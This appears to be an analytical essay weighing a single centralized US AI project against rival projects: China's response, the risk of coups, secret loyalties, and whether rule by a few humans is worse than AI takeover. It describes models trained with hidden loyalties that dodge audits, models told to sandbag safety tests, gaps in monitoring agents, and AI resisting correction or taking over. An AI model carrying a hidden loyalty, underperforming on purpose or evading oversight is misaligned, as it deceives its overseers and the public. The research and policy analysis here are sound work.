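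Rendall and colleagues question whether the threat of war is credible. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's computer research while superintelligence is still theoretical and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. They think war would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. But a single project would want to pause at about that point, and outsiders might not be able to tell that it had.

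Rival countries seem more likely to sabotage a single project than to go to war over it, since they can deny sabotage and repeat it. Sabotage would probably delay the project by months rather than end it, and it is counted as a delay in the table above. Spreading a merged project's chips over many sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but not from a disloyal employee with access to every site.

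### How far behind China is in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best models with public weights were four months behind on average in Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, and about three months behind in Raschka's estimate for December. Chinese companies may have better private models, however.

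*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Test scores can make the United States and China look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3%. Such figures are hard to convert into a lead in months, because if both countries' models have nearly solved a test, a 3% difference could represent many months of progress or almost none.

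The uncertainty is large enough to change the result of the earlier example. If the lead before the merger is four months instead of nine, the mild response leaves the merged project with four months. It spends about 2.7 of them, which is slightly worse than the three months available to the separate companies. The strong response leaves it with no lead.

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Anthropic has said that unauthorized distillation is helping Chinese companies catch up quickly, and it wants tighter chip controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending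 lead*). Anthropic competes with those companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think it is not the only reason Chinese companies are catching up. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips.

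Chip controls can't take that knowledge away, and Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. A single project could do more to limit distillation by refusing to sell access to its best models. This would preserve more of its lead but leave everyone else with weaker AI.

### Whether a large enough lead solves the problem

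Supporters of centralization can reply that China's response matters little if China is too far behind. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a comfortable American lead would give the country time to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. Forethought accepts that centralizing might reduce the risk of AI takeover if China had too little computing power to compete.

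A shortage of chips could matter more once AI systems do the research, because those systems run on chips too. Suppose China is four months behind when AI research becomes automated, and the American project then needs six months to reach superintelligence. If China works at the same speed, it finishes four months after the Americans. If a lack of chips makes it half as fast, it needs 12 months and finishes ten months after them. The American project could then pause for most of a year, provided nobody stole its model. Separate American companies would still have only three months to pause unless common rules made them pause together, so a shortage of chips in China strengthens the case for merging.

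Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack while it is falling behind and the American government then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. A bigger lead makes a pause easier, but it also gives China more reason to fear what the United States will do afterwards.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none. When the countries are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A long lead can therefore make the American project careful while China keeps racing.

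To see what would make China stop racing, suppose that only the winner's AI can do harm, that China is sure to lose if it pauses, and that losing is worth nothing to it. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, China gains by racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If losing were worth 30% as much as winning, because the United States shared the benefits, that figure would fall to 3.7. Greater fear of AI would also make China more likely to stop, and ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reported that both countries had expressed concern about the risks. But an offer to share the benefits would change China's choice only if China expected the United States to keep its word after winning.

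## How a single project would concentrate power

The leaders of a single project would have more powerful AI than anyone else, and few people could stop them from misusing it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three developments that would help a small group seize control of a government, even in an established democracy: AI workers loyal to one person, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. All three could happen with several developers, but centralizing development would make some of them much more likely.

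### AI workers that obey one person

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A project staffed by AI would not have to persuade so many people that its aims were acceptable.

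AI workers would not automatically be loyal to whoever is in charge, and Forethought expects public pressure for them to obey the law, but leaders can push for loyalty. In one Forethought example, a president insists that military robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. They would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

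Armies usually adopt new technology slowly. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told 80,000 Hours that slow adoption worries her more, even though it might seem to leave plenty of time to prevent this outcome. An army that had rarely used AI would have little practice at vetting it, and a threat of war could then force it to deploy AI in a hurry.

AI developers are already handing much of their own work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents write over 90% of the code added at Anthropic. Agents led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Automatic monitors there flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, roughly one in a million of all records. Senior staff still make the important decisions, such as whether to release a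 model, but a leader who wanted to misuse the agents would already have fewer colleagues likely to notice.

Five projects could each replace their staff with AI in this way, but no single leader would command all the AI workers. The number of developers matters less in government. If five companies sell the army robots that put the president's orders above the law, the president controls those robots as firmly as if one company had made them all.

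### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are most likely to create one. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually run government offices or weapons.

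A model can favor one person without its users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, mentions a released frontier model that looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to be secretly loyal to a politician. If a user seemed to hold extreme views that could help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for example through violence or sabotage. They did so in about 70% of such conversations and almost never in others. Auditors who could only exchange text with the models found nothing, even when they knew the trigger. When auditors knew the politician's name but not the trigger, their direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of replies.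 But an AI monitor that read the training data could identify examples that had taught the loyalty, even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less accurate as they grew rarer.

A rival company normally has only the kind of access that failed in this experiment. An inspector who could read a single project's training data might therefore discover more than four competitors could without that access. Auditing methods may also improve. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built with hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, so that researchers can compare ways of finding them.

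Competing companies provide independent AI that can help check each other's models. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that someone who plants a secret loyalty in one company's models probably can't plant it in every other company's too. A government could therefore give the same task to models from three companies and investigate if their answers differed. If there were only one project, the only AI capable of checking its models might come from that project and share their loyalty. Every government office and weapon that used those models would then have the same weakness.

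Competitors also employ experts who have a reason to expose wrongdoing. An engineer who objects to an order can continue the same work at another company, but if there were only one project, quitting would mean giving up frontier development.

These protections last only while other developers keep up. *How much should we worry* says it is more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others, which would leave no equally capable models to check that company's models.

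### Exclusive access

AI companies sell access to very capable models partly because customers would otherwise go to a competitor. A single project would have no competitors, so Forethought, in a 2024 note, expects it to give outsiders less access to advanced AI. That would leave everyone else weaker relative to the project, including the officials and journalists meant to monitor it.

Companies already use models internally for months before they release them. Such delays will matter more if AI progress speeds up. If capability, on some measure, doubled every four months, people limited to six-month-old models would have AI about a third as capable as the best. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same delay would leave them with AI one sixty-fourth as capable.

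Access to the models could also narrow inside the project. Executives might restrict the most dangerous models to themselves on security grounds, and staff would lose access as AI replaced them. The few people left could use the models to plan a political campaign, hack military systems or design weapons without human engineers. They might also hide a secretly loyal model's abilities by telling it to do badly on safety tests.

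Of the three developments, centralizing would probably change exclusive access the most. Centralizing for safety makes this problem harder to solve, because the restrictions that keep a dangerous model away from terrorists also keep it away from anyone who might resist a coup. Forethought recommends a compromise in which several trusted groups, such as outside auditors and legislators from all major parties, get access to capabilities too dangerous to publish. A single project could do this, but only if its leaders agreed or someone made them. With five projects of similar capability, five separate groups would have powerful AI without anyone deciding to share it.

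### The tie to the head of government

Any company with very powerful AI will probably work closely with its government. But a president has limited time, as Forethought notes, and can be more closely involved with one project than with five. A single project would also get more money and other help from the government, and the two would depend more on each other. That would make it easier for an elected government to stop a reckless chief executive, but harder for anyone in the project to refuse a president who wanted to misuse its AI.

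A 2026 dispute showed what can happen when one of several AI companies refuses the government. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in autonomous weapons, the German broadcaster DW reported. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

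Anthropic could refuse and stay in business because it had other customers, and the argument took place in public. But the Pentagon could still get AI elsewhere. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the government would have had to accept its terms or take control of the company. If the government had already owned the only project, only the staff could have refused, and AI might have replaced many of them.

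### Capture without a coup

Power can also become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented scenario in which an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. Chinese and American competitors are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it merges American AI development into Project Fortress, under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

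By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse and let China win, so the president's proposal fails. The systems that produced the forecast run on Apex's technology and have a hidden bias toward Apex that less advanced models can't detect.

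By 2035, AI systems controlled by Apex and Paradox executives write most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information the other members see. The executives could openly take over, but they don't need to because the council already makes the decisions they want.

Apex gains control of the council without ever having a majority, by supplying the advice that the other six members rely on. Independent AI of similar quality might have revealed the bias in that advice. But a second company offers no protection if it has the same interests as the first, and Paradox's AI advisers also tell the public that the merger is a good idea. The scenario requires many people to miss the problem for years, including officials with their own reasons to distrust Apex. It was written to illustrate a danger, so it isn't evidence of how likely that danger is.

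The tax revenue in the story matters because governments that don't need their citizens' work have less reason to listen to them. Hadshar compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. In her rough figures for 80,000 Hours, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway, a stable democracy, 70% in the Gulf states, and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the money as its own. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, or because it depends less on oil. If the second explanation is right, even a strong democracy could be at risk once AI provides nearly all its revenue.

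Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that democracies let retired and unemployed people vote even though they produce little. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but she worries that elections would become contests over government handouts while a few company leaders made the important decisions. This could happen with several AI companies too, but a single project would give the government one main source of money and one set of leaders to please.

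### What the prize does to people

Some critics compare control of a single project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who uses it. People behave well partly because they depend on others, who can criticize them or refuse to help. Someone who controlled the only superintelligent AI would no longer need anyone's approval, so even a leader who began with good intentions could drift far from them.

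The people who most wanted power would also compete hardest to lead the project, while those who were wary of power might turn the job down. Well-meaning leaders might also abuse power, because they find it hard to imagine themselves doing so and may persuade themselves that each step toward personal control makes the world safer.

The prospect of a single project could cause some of the racing that centralizing is supposed to prevent. 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to end up in control may make powerful people more willing to take risks. For example, if companies expect the government to put the leading developer in charge of a merger, each has a new reason to rush.

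Unless their leaders colluded, having several projects would reduce the temptation, because each leader would have to deal with the others. A leader who reluctantly took the job to stop a dangerous race might still use the power well. 80,000 Hours considers this possible but unlikely. The comparison with the Ring is a good reason to distrust people who are sure they can be trusted, but it doesn't show whether a single project is more dangerous than the race it would end.

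### How concentrated power would be anyway

Centralizing AI development might add little to the concentration of power if power will become very concentrated anyway. A few companies already control much of what AI developers need. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

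Supporters can add that an intelligence explosion may leave one company far ahead of everyone else. Its leaders would then have exclusive access to the best AI, with no charter and perhaps no outside oversight. If the alternative is an accidental monopoly like this, a planned one could concentrate power less.

Having more developers also means more people might try to seize power. Suppose the leaders of each project have a 10% chance of trying. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one group tries is 41%. If a single project's attempt would succeed half the time, the risk of a successful seizure is 5%. Five projects would be safer only if each attempt had less than about a 10% chance of success. That is plausible if the five have similar AI, because the other four could resist an attempt by one, but not if one is far ahead. Leaders of a single project might also be more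 likely to try, since they would have a better chance of winning.

There are good reasons to expect power to stay more widely spread if nobody centralizes development. Automated research may speed up progress only a little, which would let slower companies catch up. Competition would keep capable models on sale to the public. 80,000 Hours notes that most people who are powerful today would lose out if a small group took over, so they have strong reason to resist. A single project would take away some of the tools they could use to resist.

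Centralizing therefore concentrates power most when the developers would otherwise have stayed close in capability, which is also when racing is most dangerous and a single project could do the most for safety. If one company would have pulled far ahead anyway, it could slow down without a merger, and its competitors could do little to check its power. The closer the race would have been, the larger both the safety benefit and the extra concentration of power are likely to be, so predicting whether the race will stay close isn't enough to decide whether centralizing is worthwhile.

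### Whether written checks would last

A charter could limit what a single project does with its power. Forethought's 2024 note suggests restricting the project's right to buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Forethought's 2025 report also suggests having courts, legislators and, ideally, allied governments supervise the project, and dividing authority among its leaders.

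Such checks are easier to reverse than competition. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its competitors, whatever its leaders want, whereas a project that breaks its charter faces consequences only if someone enforces the charter. By the time enforcement was needed, judges and legislators might be relying on the project's AI for advice, and AI might have replaced the employees who would have reported a violation. In its 2024 note, Forethought asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and said it had not seen a plan that came close to being robust enough.

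Forethought's later report makes the best case for written checks. Some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove. For example, the project could require several people to approve any use of a model that lacks the usual restrictions, and different human teams could control different stages of training. A leader who tried to abolish these rules would alert opponents in time for them to act. Many people would take power if it came to them easily but would not plot to get it, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts. Powerful people also have a reason to support strong checks now, because none of them knows who will end up in charge.

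That last reason disappears once someone is in charge, so the checks would have to be in place before then. They would also need enforcers the project's leaders couldn't fire. Separate training teams, for example, offer little protection if one person can fire them all.

The Anthropic dispute is mixed evidence about outside enforcement. A federal judge ruled against the government, but a Pentagon official announced that the company was still a "supply chain risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). In September, an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts in a separate case (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic could at least afford to fight in court and had a business to protect, while an employee of a government project who objected to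 the same uses would have had neither advantage.

Competition isn't permanent either. Companies can merge or collude, and a government may have to enforce competition law against firms that have become very powerful. But someone who wanted to remove every check would have to defeat or win over several organizations, each with its own AI, rather than just the supervisors of a single project.

A single project's supervisors would be in a stronger position if they had their own copies of its best models, running on computers the project didn't control. A court or legislature could then test the project's claims without relying on the project's advice. The copies might still contain a secret loyalty, so the supervisors would also need access to the training data. Each copy would also be another target for thieves, which would weaken the security argument for having a single project.

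## Whether rule by a few humans is better than AI takeover

If every check on a single project failed, a small group might rule for as long as civilization lasted. How much that possibility should count against the project depends on how bad it would be compared with AI takeover, which supporters want to prevent. Relative badness, or r, is the loss from lasting power concentration divided by the loss from AI takeover. Each loss is measured against a future in which neither happens.

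In the table, that ordinary future scores 100 and a universe with nothing of value in it scores 0.

| Belief | AI takeover | Rule by a few | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers would govern as well as anyone else, or soon hand power back | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| People would live comfortably but lose half of what the future could have offered | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Rulers would leave nothing worth having, and neither would AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
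| Misaligned AI would keep some human values, and the rulers would keep fewer | 40 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Rulers would cause so much suffering that an empty universe would be better | 0 | −50 | 1.5 |

The value of r depends on what the rulers would do with the world, what AI would do with it, and how good the ordinary future would be. If the ordinary future scores only 60, because elected governments with superintelligence would also make serious mistakes, r in the second row falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

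### The argument that human takeover is worse

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) argues that r plausibly exceeds 1. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, first compares the average AI with the average human. He describes the AI models of early 2025 as humble, cooperative and kind, and says evolution made humans partly selfish. He also doubts that AI would care about things people find alien, because he expects AI and people to divide the world into similar concepts.

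But neither the average AI nor the average human will take over the world. An AI that takes over has resisted human control, and a person who takes over has chosen to dominate everyone else, so either takeover is evidence of bad values. Davidson thinks this evidence may be weaker for AI. Developers train models both to accept correction and to have good values. A takeover shows that the training to accept correction failed. The training in good values probably went less well too, but it might have largely worked, since capable AI may resist correction for reasons that have little to do with its other values.

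Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of powerful AI systems have bad values, and that each of those has a 20% chance of taking over. If each system with good values has a 1% chance, an AI that has taken over is 83% likely to have bad values. If that 1% is instead 10%, perhaps because a system with good values believes that it would rule well, the 83% drops to 33%. Suppose also that 5% of the humans in a position to take over are ruthless, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to do it. A human who has taken over is then about 34% likely to be ruthless.

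The figure for humans also depends on how they gain power. Someone who steals a model and uses it to conquer the world has shown more ruthlessness than a project director who ends up in control because everyone relies on the project's AI. One reply to Davidson points out that good security leads to better human rulers on average but does not improve the values of an AI willing to scheme against people. A well-guarded single project might lower r in this way, although the contest to lead it would favor people who want power.

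In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. Importance depends on likelihood as well as badness, so this ranking is compatible with an r above or below 1. Davidson expects a coup's results to last because many people want power, and those who used AI to seize it could keep it.

### Replies to Davidson

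Davidson's comparison is most convincing if alignment is fairly easy. A reply in the discussion of his essay argues that the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. Models that learn mostly from human writing, with a little training on human feedback, may turn out kind, but models trained with rewards for completing tasks, as OpenAI had already done with o1, may not. Davidson partly agrees. He says that such rewards favor whatever drives make AI productive and successful, and that AI with those drives might use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

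Other critics doubt that good behavior today is evidence of good values, because a misaligned AI could be waiting for its chance. One defender of Davidson replied that an AI that acts kindly in every situation simply is kind. But nobody can observe how an AI behaves once it really controls the world, which is the situation that matters for r.

Centralizing changes the outcome only if alignment would otherwise narrowly fail. An AI that narrowly escaped control might still have many human values, and more of them than an AI built in a world where alignment was hopeless. Someone deciding whether to centralize should therefore use a somewhat higher r than someone comparing human and AI takeover in general.

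Survival is a strong reason to think r is below 1. Almost no one wants humanity to die out, while an AI might cause extinction as a side effect of many goals. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved, admired or feared, also involves other people. But a ruler with superintelligence would not need other people's cooperation, and might find AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. One critic argues that Hitler, given the power to replace anyone on Earth with something he preferred, would plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity.

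Extinction is permanent, whereas even a terrible human regime might eventually improve because its ruler can die or have a change of heart. But superintelligence might make the ruler immortal and give them excellent advice on staying in power, so the chance of recovery lowers r less than history would suggest.

Many people have strong views about how everyone should live, and a dictator who wanted to live as long as possible might claim all the matter and energy within reach. It therefore seems too hopeful to think, as some people do, that a dictator would do most harm nearby and care little about distant galaxies, leaving most of the future in good condition.

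### Whether secure power would make rulers kinder

These replies mostly treat a ruler's character as fixed. A more optimistic argument holds that secure power would improve it. Past rulers could always lose power, and often their lives with it. They needed their subjects' labor, and their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler with obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. If fear and competition made past rulers cruel, a ruler free of both might gradually become kinder. One advocate of this view puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90% to 99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%, but is very uncertain and thinks the early years could be rough.

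Pessimists expect rule by a few humans to go terribly because they think people behave worse when they answer to no one. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well but the people of the Congo horribly. Pessimists attribute the difference to his much greater power over the Congolese, while optimists attribute it to his desire for rubber, which he could get only by forcing people to work.

Other cases are just as hard to interpret. Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced financial ruin. That supports the optimists, since a ruler with superintelligence would not need anyone's labor. But the United States did not need the labor of Native Americans either, and it destroyed their societies to get their land. Some disasters came from bad information rather than malice. A Soviet regional official promised Khrushchev that he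 would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. An honest superintelligent adviser could have warned Khrushchev.

Rulers can do great harm for reasons other than greed and ignorance. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) write that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. But these rulers all had enemies, so their crimes can't show whether a fanatic would soften after a century of perfect safety.

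The optimistic estimate also assumes that rulers would spend some of that century questioning their values, but comfort could make them complacent. A three-year-old who got everything they asked for and never faced an unwanted challenge would probably not grow into a wise adult, and an adult with unlimited power might not become wise either. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and fanaticism could survive even long and careful thought, and people who are certain they are right have little reason to reconsider their values.

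Optimists say that a superintelligence advising a ruler would have to be very good at telling truth from falsehood, so it would flatter the ruler only on request. Pessimists reply that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would make that request. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that leaders won't accept AI that can refuse them. A single instruction would be enough to turn an honest adviser into a flatterer, but the ruler would at least know that the flattery was deliberate.

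Both sides think that competition makes rulers worse. An American project with a Chinese rival would not give its leaders the security that the optimistic argument requires, at least until the project had won. The argument therefore applies better to a worldwide monopoly. It also applies better to a small group than to one person, because the other members could restrain a sadist.

The best evidence for optimism is that most people treat children and pets kindly, despite having great power over them. Wealthy people usually give little to strangers, but if the economy grew enormously, even 1% of it could make everyone rich. Pessimists answer that a ruler could create new favorites and spend that wealth on them instead. Putting the chance of a good outcome at 90% seems too confident, since it relies on a change of character that no one has observed under these conditions. Expecting disaster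 by default also seems too confident, because much of the cruelty in history served purposes that superintelligence would make unnecessary.

### The range of r

A reader with no firm view might score AI takeover between 0 and 30 and rule by a few humans between 40 and 70, which gives an r between 0.3 and about 0.9. Stronger views can put r outside this range. A reader who expects AI takeover to mean extinction, and gives human rulers a 95% chance of scoring 95 and a 5% chance of scoring 0, gets an r of about 0.1. A reader who expects misaligned AI to be fairly kind and human rulers to be ruthless gets an r above 1, as in the fourth row of the table above.

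A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover, which would raise r. Most people would oppose a usurper, so the usurper would have to rely on AI and would have few trustworthy humans to check it. Davidson told Filan that a president who wrongly believed a robot army was loyal would be making it easier for the AI to take over. If 20% of human takeovers ended this way and r would otherwise be 0.4, r would rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. However, an AI that seized a country and then handed it to the usurper would have given some evidence that it was obedient.

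Deliberate cruelty could matter more than all of this. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering, and Althaus warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a group that could include most of humanity. Future technology could let either inflict suffering on an enormous scale. A misaligned AI with goals unrelated to human suffering might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep people alive to hurt them.

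The next table shows how a small chance of human rule ending in a cruel regime affects r, assuming r would be 0.4 if cruelty were impossible.

| Chance of a cruel regime | Cruelty as bad as AI takeover | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 1.36 | 10.4 |

The chances in the table match the optimistic estimate of 1% to 10% for very bad outcomes, so even someone optimistic about most rulers could arrive at an r above 1. Historical evidence can't settle how much worse extreme suffering is than extinction, because that is a moral judgment. If two readers agreed on every fact about rulers and on a 5% chance of cruelty, one could still put r at 0.5 and the other at 5.

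AI might be cruel too, for example if it learned human hatreds from its training data or cared about people in a distorted way. Suppose such cruelty would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary AI takeover, and human rule has a 5% chance of producing it. If AI takeover has a 1% chance of producing it, r falls from 5.4 to 2.7, and if the chance is also 5%, r is about 0.9. For readers who care most about the worst outcomes, r therefore depends mainly on whether humans or AI are more likely to be cruel, much more than on how either would usually behave.

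The same arithmetic is relevant to choosing who should lead a single project. Althaus and Baumann look for ways to reduce the influence of malevolent people. If cruelty would be 100 times as bad as AI takeover, reducing its chance from 5% to 1% would lower r from 5.4 to 1.4. Improving all the other possible rulers enough to halve r without cruelty, from 0.4 to 0.2, would lower overall r only to 5.2.

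## When the trade breaks even

Whether to centralize AI development depends not only on r but also on how much a single project would change the chances of AI takeover and of lasting power concentration. Someone who thinks rule by a few humans would be only a third as bad as AI takeover should still reject a project that made such rule much more likely but barely reduced the chance of takeover.

### The condition

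Let m be the chance of AI takeover, and c the chance of lasting power concentration if AI does not take over. A subscript 0 marks the values with several projects, and a subscript 1 the values with one. If AI takeover counts as a loss of 1, lasting power concentration is a loss of r, and the expected loss is

m + (1 − m)·c·r.

The factor 1 − m is there because a few humans can rule only if AI has not taken over first. Centralizing is better when

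m₁ + (1 − m₁)·c₁·r < m₀ + (1 − m₀)·c₀·r,

and solving for r gives

r < (m₀ − m₁) / [(1 − m₁)·c₁ − (1 − m₀)·c₀].

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is the fall in the chance of AI takeover divided by the rise in the overall chance of lasting power concentration. The last step assumes that the bracket is positive. If a single project lowered both chances, the bracket would be negative and centralizing would be better at any r.

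The cases below use invented figures. In all of them, c₀ is 10%.

| AI takeover, several projects (m₀) | AI takeover, one project (m₁) | Power concentration, one project (c₁) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.8 |
| 8% | 7% | 25% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 15% | 12.5% | 1.9 |

In the first row, the overall chance of lasting power concentration is 80% × 10% = 8% with several projects and 85% × 25% = 21.25% with one. Centralizing therefore lowers misalignment risk by 5 percentage points and raises the risk of lasting power concentration by 13.25, so the trade breaks even at an r of 5/13.25, or about 0.38. A reader with an r of 0.3 should favor this project, and a reader with an r of 0.5 should oppose it. Moderate values of r run from about 0.3 to 0.9, so most moderate readers would reject this project. All of them would accept the project in the second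 row and reject the one in the third.

### Why safer AI leaves more room for misuse

If an AI takeover is prevented, humans could still misuse AI. In the second row, the single project prevents AI takeover in 25 of every 100 possible futures, but about 6 of those 25 then end in lasting rule by a few people. Those 6 account for nearly half of the increase in the risk of such rule. The rest of the increase comes from futures that would have escaped AI takeover anyway and are now more likely to end under a few rulers.

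On average, saving a future from AI takeover is worth 1 − c₁r. If c₁ is 25%, this value is zero when r is 4. If r is higher than 4, the project would do harm by preventing AI takeover, because the average future it saved would be worse than takeover. Few people would put r that high, but it would be for someone who thinks human rule has a 5% chance of producing cruelty 100 times as bad as AI takeover.

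*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls this conflict the AGI alignment tradeoff. Alignment would prevent a catastrophe in which AGI might seize power for itself, but it would also make it possible for operators to use AGI to dominate everyone else. They could not get a misaligned AGI to carry out a long plan.

The two philosophers do not think the tradeoff is inevitable. If developers aligned AGI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would have no one left to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees. AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to help anyone else do so. But it might instead be aligned well enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be liable to take over.

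Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect several current techniques to increase the risk of misuse. Training on human feedback can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can remove the refusals. Safety researchers often want AI to accept correction from people, and whoever can correct such a system can also give it new goals. AI that firmly resisted misuse would be safer in this respect, but few customers want an assistant that refuses their requests, and such AI would be harder to correct if its goals were wrong.

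The chance of power concentration therefore depends on how developers make AI safer. Suppose a new alignment method cuts the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 10% while the number of projects stays the same. If c stays at 10%, the overall chance of lasting power concentration rises only from 8% to 9%, and the method is worth using at any r below 10. If the method makes AI so obedient that c doubles, the overall chance rises to 18% and the break-even ratio drops to 1.

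Reducing competitive pressure can lower both risks, because haste makes both takeover and misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure that lowers one risk without raising the other a "uniform improvement", and they think measures against racing may qualify. Centralizing development only partly qualifies. It reduces racing, but it also puts powerful AI in fewer hands, which they consider a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse.

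### What moves the break-even ratio

For this decision, the estimated fall in the chance of AI takeover usually matters more than the starting chance, though much of the debate about AI risk is about the latter. The next table gives the break-even ratio for different starting chances and falls, with c₀ at 10% and c₁ at 25%.

| AI takeover with several projects | Falls by 1 point | Falls by 5 points | Falls by 10 points |
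|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.57 | 1.0 |

Raising the starting chance of AI takeover from 10% to 50% less than doubles the ratio, while raising the fall in that chance from 1 percentage point to 10 multiplies it by about eight. Two people who agree that the chance of takeover is 20% can therefore reach opposite conclusions about centralizing, if one expects a single project without competitors to put more effort into safety and the other expects it to rush anyway.

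The starting risk still matters indirectly, because a larger risk can be reduced by more. If centralizing removed a quarter of the risk whatever its size, the break-even ratio would be 0.14 for someone who put the starting risk at 8%, 0.38 at 20% and 1.2 at 50%.

How the project is designed can matter more than whether to have one. Suppose a reader's r is 0.5, and the certainty of an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 points.

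| Arrangement | AI takeover | Power concentration if AI does not take over | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 20% | 10% | 24.0 |
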